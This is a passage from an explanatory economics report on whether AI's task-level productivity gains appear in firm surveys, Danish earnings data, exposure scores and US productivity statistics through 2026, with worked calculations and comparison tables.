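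## Do task-level gains show up in firms' results and national statistics?

Merali extrapolated from tasks lasting about 26 minutes to forecast that AI will raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu also started from task-level evidence but forecast a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, according to the literature review in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). The two forecasts define productivity slightly differently, but most of the gap comes from how Merali and Acemoglu scale up gains on single tasks to the whole economy.

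### From one task to a whole economy

The basic calculation multiplies four numbers:

costs saved = share of tasks affected × share of workers using AI × time saved on those tasks × labour's share of costs

Suppose AI can help with tasks that take up 30% of working time. If 40% of workers use it and finish those tasks in 25% less time, they save 3% of all working time (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25). If labour makes up 60% of costs, total costs fall by about 1.8%. Acemoglu's calculation uses a similar idea, Hulten's theorem, which says that a small improvement in one activity raises the economy's productivity in proportion to that activity's size.

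| Change to the example | Working time saved | Costs saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| AI affects 10% of tasks, not 30% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 80% of workers use AI, not 40% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| AI saves half the time, not a quarter | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| Labour's share is 52.7%, not 60% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| The first three inputs are all a third lower | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| The first three inputs are all a third higher | 7.1% | 4.3% |

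Labour's share of output in American businesses outside farming was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. This figure matters less than the other three inputs, which economists know much less precisely. If each of those three could be off by a third in either direction, the highest estimate would be eight times the lowest.

The inputs must also describe the same people. If the 40% who use AI are mostly office staff, AI might help with half of their work and only a sixth of everyone else's. The average across both groups is still 30%, and using it would give a time saving of 3%, but the actual saving is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 5%.

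A growth forecast also depends on how long the gain takes to arrive. A 1.8% gain adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth if it is spread over ten years, and 0.6 if it is spread over three. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used a framework similar to Acemoglu's and estimated 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). The Canadian bank BMO reports that most private-sector economists expect 0.1 to 0.3 points a year.

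### What the calculation leaves out

Chatbots create new work, including checking their output. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful. Of the new tasks that chatbots had created, 35% involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved fitting the tools into existing work. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported new work because of chatbots, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use.

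In the example above, a user saves 25 minutes on a 100-minute task. If a colleague then spends ten minutes checking the result, the net saving is 15 minutes, and the cost saving for the economy falls from 1.8% to 1.1%.

Other steps in the job may also limit the gain. Suppose a team drafts ten contracts a week and one lawyer can review ten. If AI lets the team draft 13, the firm still completes ten until it finds more time for review.

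The calculation also assumes that workers spend all the time they save on equally valuable work. *The Economist* made this criticism of some productivity data in *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. In a Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they moved saved time to other job tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. The survey doesn't show what those other tasks were worth. If an hour spent on them was worth half as much as an average hour, the employer's gain would be half as large.

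Some omissions make the estimate too low. For example, a firm may use AI to offer a product it could not make before, which saves no time on any existing task. Baslandze and colleagues found that gains in revenue per worker were most closely associated with investing in AI to improve products or reach customers better, rather than to cut costs.

### Danish pay and hours

Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch. They compared how pay changed for chatbot users and similar non-users in the same occupations.

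Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than comparable workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. Chatbots can't explain this gap because it existed before ChatGPT came out, which is why it matters to compare changes in earnings rather than levels.

After allowing for such gaps, the effects on earnings, hours and hourly pay were all close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, had no measurable gains. Changes in employment and total wages were similar at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and at those that did not.

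Pay could stay flat while output rose. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated average time savings of 3% and found that little of the gain reached wages. If employers passed on a third of a 3% gain, pay would rise by 1%, an increase too small for the later study to rule out. The rest could go to profit or lower prices. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't test this because their data on firms' finances stopped in 2022.

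In the example, a worker who saves 25% of the time on 30% of tasks saves 7.5% overall, two and a half times the Danish figure of 3%. If 40% of workers used AI and saved 3% of their time, the economy would save 1.2% of working time and about 0.7% of costs.

However, chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation. The earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, though too few moved to raise the average. Chatbots may have helped them learn unfamiliar work, but people often change occupation for better pay anyway.

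The study ends before coding agents became widespread. It also compares users with non-users, so it would miss any effect that reached both groups equally. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such effects were small, partly because almost no non-users believed that AI had changed their pay.

### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. The average reported gain was 0.29%. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

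The 0.29% average partly reflects how the researchers converted answers into numbers. They counted every gain below 5% as 2.5% and every larger one as 7.5%. If 11% of firms had small gains and the rest reported no change, the average would be 0.11 × 2.5% = 0.28%, close to the published figure. If the typical small gain was actually 1%, the average would be 0.11%.

Light use helps explain the small effect. American employees in a companion survey used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If AI cut the time needed for that work by 25%, it would have taken 2.4 hours without AI. The 0.6 hours saved is 1.5% of a 40-hour week, half the 3% in the example.

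Yotzov and colleagues show that the executives they surveyed forecast their own firms' sales and employment well a year ahead. This makes the respondents credible, but it doesn't test whether they can separate AI's effect from everything else that changes sales. Their expectations also moved quickly, with British executives expecting a three-year gain of 1.5% in early 2025 and 1.9% by the end of the year.

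Baslandze and colleagues asked nearly 750 finance executives at American firms how much AI had raised labour productivity in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8%. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and headcount, and used the answers to calculate the change in revenue per worker. By this measure, the gain was only about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% elsewhere.

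Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue will probably arrive later, and that some quality improvements do not yet appear in sales. Executives may also overestimate AI, as METR's developers did when they believed they had worked faster. The 2026 results will help settle this, because the executives expected revenue per worker in high-skill services and finance to rise by more than 2% that year. If revenue again falls well short of the gains they perceive, delay will be a less convincing explanation.

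Firms' results don't yet settle the question either. Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms with higher productivity, and with faster productivity growth in 2025, were more likely to use AI. But successful firms may adopt new tools sooner, just as better-paid Danes did. One earlier study they summarise links AI investment to new products and higher company value. Another found that firms whose staff did work highly exposed to AI gained about 5% in relative value in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. That result shows that investors expected those firms to benefit, but it doesn't show that their profits later rose.

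### Did exposure scores predict what happened?

Before there was much evidence of AI's effects, researchers scored occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could speed up. The best-known scores, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, first appeared in 2023. Humlum and Vestergaard used them to choose the 11 occupations they studied, which include software developers, journalists, accountants and teachers.

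The scores did identify jobs where people would use chatbots. In exposed occupations, 41% of workers had used one at work even when their workplace offered no encouragement, tools or training, and 93% had when it offered all three. But the survey covers only exposed occupations, so it can't show how much lower use was elsewhere. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports American industry data that are also consistent with the scores, with adoption highest in professional services, information, finance and education.

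Exposure to AI did not predict pay in Denmark. None of the 11 occupations studied showed a significant effect of chatbot use on earnings, and their combined share of the country's hours and earnings stayed at 20% before and after ChatGPT's release.

The strongest evidence for exposure scores comes from hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied American payroll records and estimated that generative AI had cut the relative employment of workers aged 22 to 25 by 16% in the most exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. Exposure therefore predicted where young people's jobs would decline, though AI may not have been the cause. Firms might also have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, which would affect adopters and non-adopters alike.

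Exposure scores also don't show whether demand for workers will rise or fall. In a study of freelance work that Yotzov and colleagues cite, demand for writing and translation fell by 20% to 50% after ChatGPT's launch, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, says in 第一财经's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026) that hospitals now want more radiologists because each can read more scans with AI, although people once predicted that AI would make radiologists useless. A forecaster would need to know how much more of a service customers buy when it becomes cheaper, which exposure scores don't measure.

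### American productivity in 2026

The official measure of labour productivity is output per hour worked. The latest figures, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), cover businesses outside farming.

| Quarter of 2026 | Annualised growth on the previous quarter | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Third, first estimate | 3.6% | 2.1% |
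| Third, revised | 4.9% | 2.4% |

The 4.9% growth rate is the highest since the third quarter of 2020, but it is annualised, so actual growth over the three months was about 1.2%. The yearly figures are steadier, but one revision still raised the third quarter's yearly growth by 0.3 points. The 1.8% gain in the example, spread over a decade, would add only 0.2 points a year, so a single year's productivity figures can't confirm or refute a forecast of that size.

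Whether recent productivity growth looks strong also depends on the baseline. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% average between 2007 and 2019 but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

To look for AI's part, economists split labour productivity growth into its sources. Workers may have more equipment, better skills or busier machines. What remains is total factor productivity, the part that economists usually credit to better technology and methods. Li compares three periods:

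| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour | Part from total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2004 | 3.3% | 2.0 points |
| 2005 to 2022 | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7 points |

Growth in output per hour rose by one percentage point after 2022, but total factor productivity accounts for only 0.2 points of the rise. Investment and heavier use of existing equipment and staff contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution. Some of that investment is in data centres, so AI may be raising labour productivity by adding expensive equipment, even if it hasn't yet made the average office much more efficient.

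Industry data weaken the case for a large effect so far. Of the four industries with the highest AI adoption, only professional services contributed more to growth in 2024 and 2025 than before the pandemic. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), by economists at the Kansas City Fed, found that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the national pickup.

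Newer figures for the information industry look more promising. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy. Output per worker in the industry has grown by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, so the latest rise is about six points above average. The industry employs only 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so it accounts for roughly 7% of output. The extra six points would therefore add about 0.4 points to national growth.

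However, that gain may not come from using AI. The industry includes software publishers and data centres. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) note that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. A company that sells billions of dollars of AI services with a few thousand staff raises output per worker in its industry, even if its customers become no more productive.

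Economists draw different conclusions from these numbers. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University argued in the *Financial Times* in early 2026 that AI's effect had begun to appear. According to Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?*, he estimated that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025 and noted that output stayed strong while official revisions cut payroll growth by 403,000 jobs. Successful automation would produce more output with fewer workers, but so would heavier use of existing staff.

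Jason Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to US productivity since 2019. Output per hour grew by about 14% over that time, so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of the growth. Executives' answers imply a similar fraction, since their 0.29% gain over three years is about a twenty-fifth of what American businesses would gain in that time at Li's 2.5% a year. Mihov accepts that AI has raised productivity in some fields, but he doesn't think it drove the national growth of 2024 and 2025, and he calculated in July that total factor productivity was falling in 2026. Carollo and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Board, conclude that the recent pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI.

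Better statistics might narrow the disagreement. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* explains that the US national accounts have no separate line for AI. The paper therefore estimates AI's effect indirectly, and its results were less reliable under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

### Will the gains arrive later?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Strong productivity growth followed in the late 1990s. Electricity took longer. Commercial electric lighting appeared in 1879, but factories changed fundamentally only in the 1920s, when each machine got its own motor, according to the San Francisco Fed (2026). If AI is a similar general-purpose technology, one with uses across the economy, small effects in 2026 would be normal.

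The usual explanation is that firms must reorganise before a new technology raises their productivity. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and five of them spend a year training colleagues and rewriting procedures. Output falls to 95, and measured productivity falls by 5% because the statistics mostly don't count training and reorganisation as investment. If the same 100 workers later make 110 units a year, productivity will be 16% above its low point but only 10% above where it started. Economists call this fall and later rise a productivity J-curve.

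Furman thinks some American firms are at the bottom of the J-curve, where staff are working out how to use AI but output has not yet risen. He estimates that perhaps 10% of firms have found large gains, while most have not adopted AI on any scale. The Danish workplaces also fit the early stage of a J-curve, since they were spending time on training, integration and checking without measurable effects on pay or hours.

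Weak results now are consistent with both a delayed gain and no gain. Comparisons with electricity and computers favour the delay explanation because people pick these examples from technologies that eventually succeeded. A fair comparison would also include technologies that firms adopted just as enthusiastically but that never raised national productivity.

If AI's gains are only delayed, firms that trained their staff and reorganised in 2023 or 2024 should have higher sales per worker than similar late adopters by 2028 or so. If they never pull ahead, that would count against the delay argument. In Denmark, workers who had adopted chatbots by 2023 had no extra pay by the end of 2024, but two years is short compared with the time electricity took to raise productivity.

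The view that gains are merely delayed would also be weaker if executives' dated forecasts proved wrong, including the 1.4% gain that Yotzov's respondents expected by about the end of 2028. Total factor productivity grew by 2% a year in the boom of 1996 to 2004. If it is still growing at 0.7% a year in the early 2030s, the comparison with computers will look poor. Gains that stayed within firms that sell AI would suggest that customers were not learning to use it well.

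Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon bet $400 on how fast American productivity would grow this decade, with Brynjolfsson taking the optimistic side (Marketplace, 2025). Even if Brynjolfsson wins, AI may not have caused the faster growth, since productivity growth this decade was already above its earlier rate before most firms used generative AI.

### The six tests applied to estimates of wider gains

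The table covers three ways of forecasting AI's effect beyond the single task.

| Test | Task savings scaled up to the economy | Executives' estimates | Exposure scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Improves on past output | Unproven. Similar methods give 0.07 to 1.24 points a year | Unproven. Executives forecast sales well, but nobody has tested their estimates of AI's part | Mixed. Young workers' jobs declined in exposed occupations, but pay did not change |
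| 2. Works on new data | Unproven | Unproven. Results for 2026 will allow a first check | Partial pass. The decline in young workers' jobs appeared in both the United States and Denmark |
| 3. Close to finished work | Fail. The calculation leaves out checking and delays elsewhere | Partial pass. Sales per employee is a real result, though AI's share of it is a guess | Fail. The scores describe what AI could do |
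| 4. Stable and checkable | Mixed. Anyone can redo the calculation, but errors of a third in its inputs change the answer eightfold | Mixed. Outsiders can't check the answers, and two methods gave 1.8% and less than 1% | Pass. Other researchers can reuse the published scores |
| 5. Keeps its meaning under reward | Doubtful. Some inputs come from companies that sell AI | Doubtful. Executives may want to justify what they have spent | Better. Nobody earns a bonus for raising an occupation's score |
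| 6. Survives changed conditions | Doubtful. Use and time saved change with each generation of models | Doubtful. British expectations rose by a quarter within a year | Doubtful. The 2023 scores predate coding agents |
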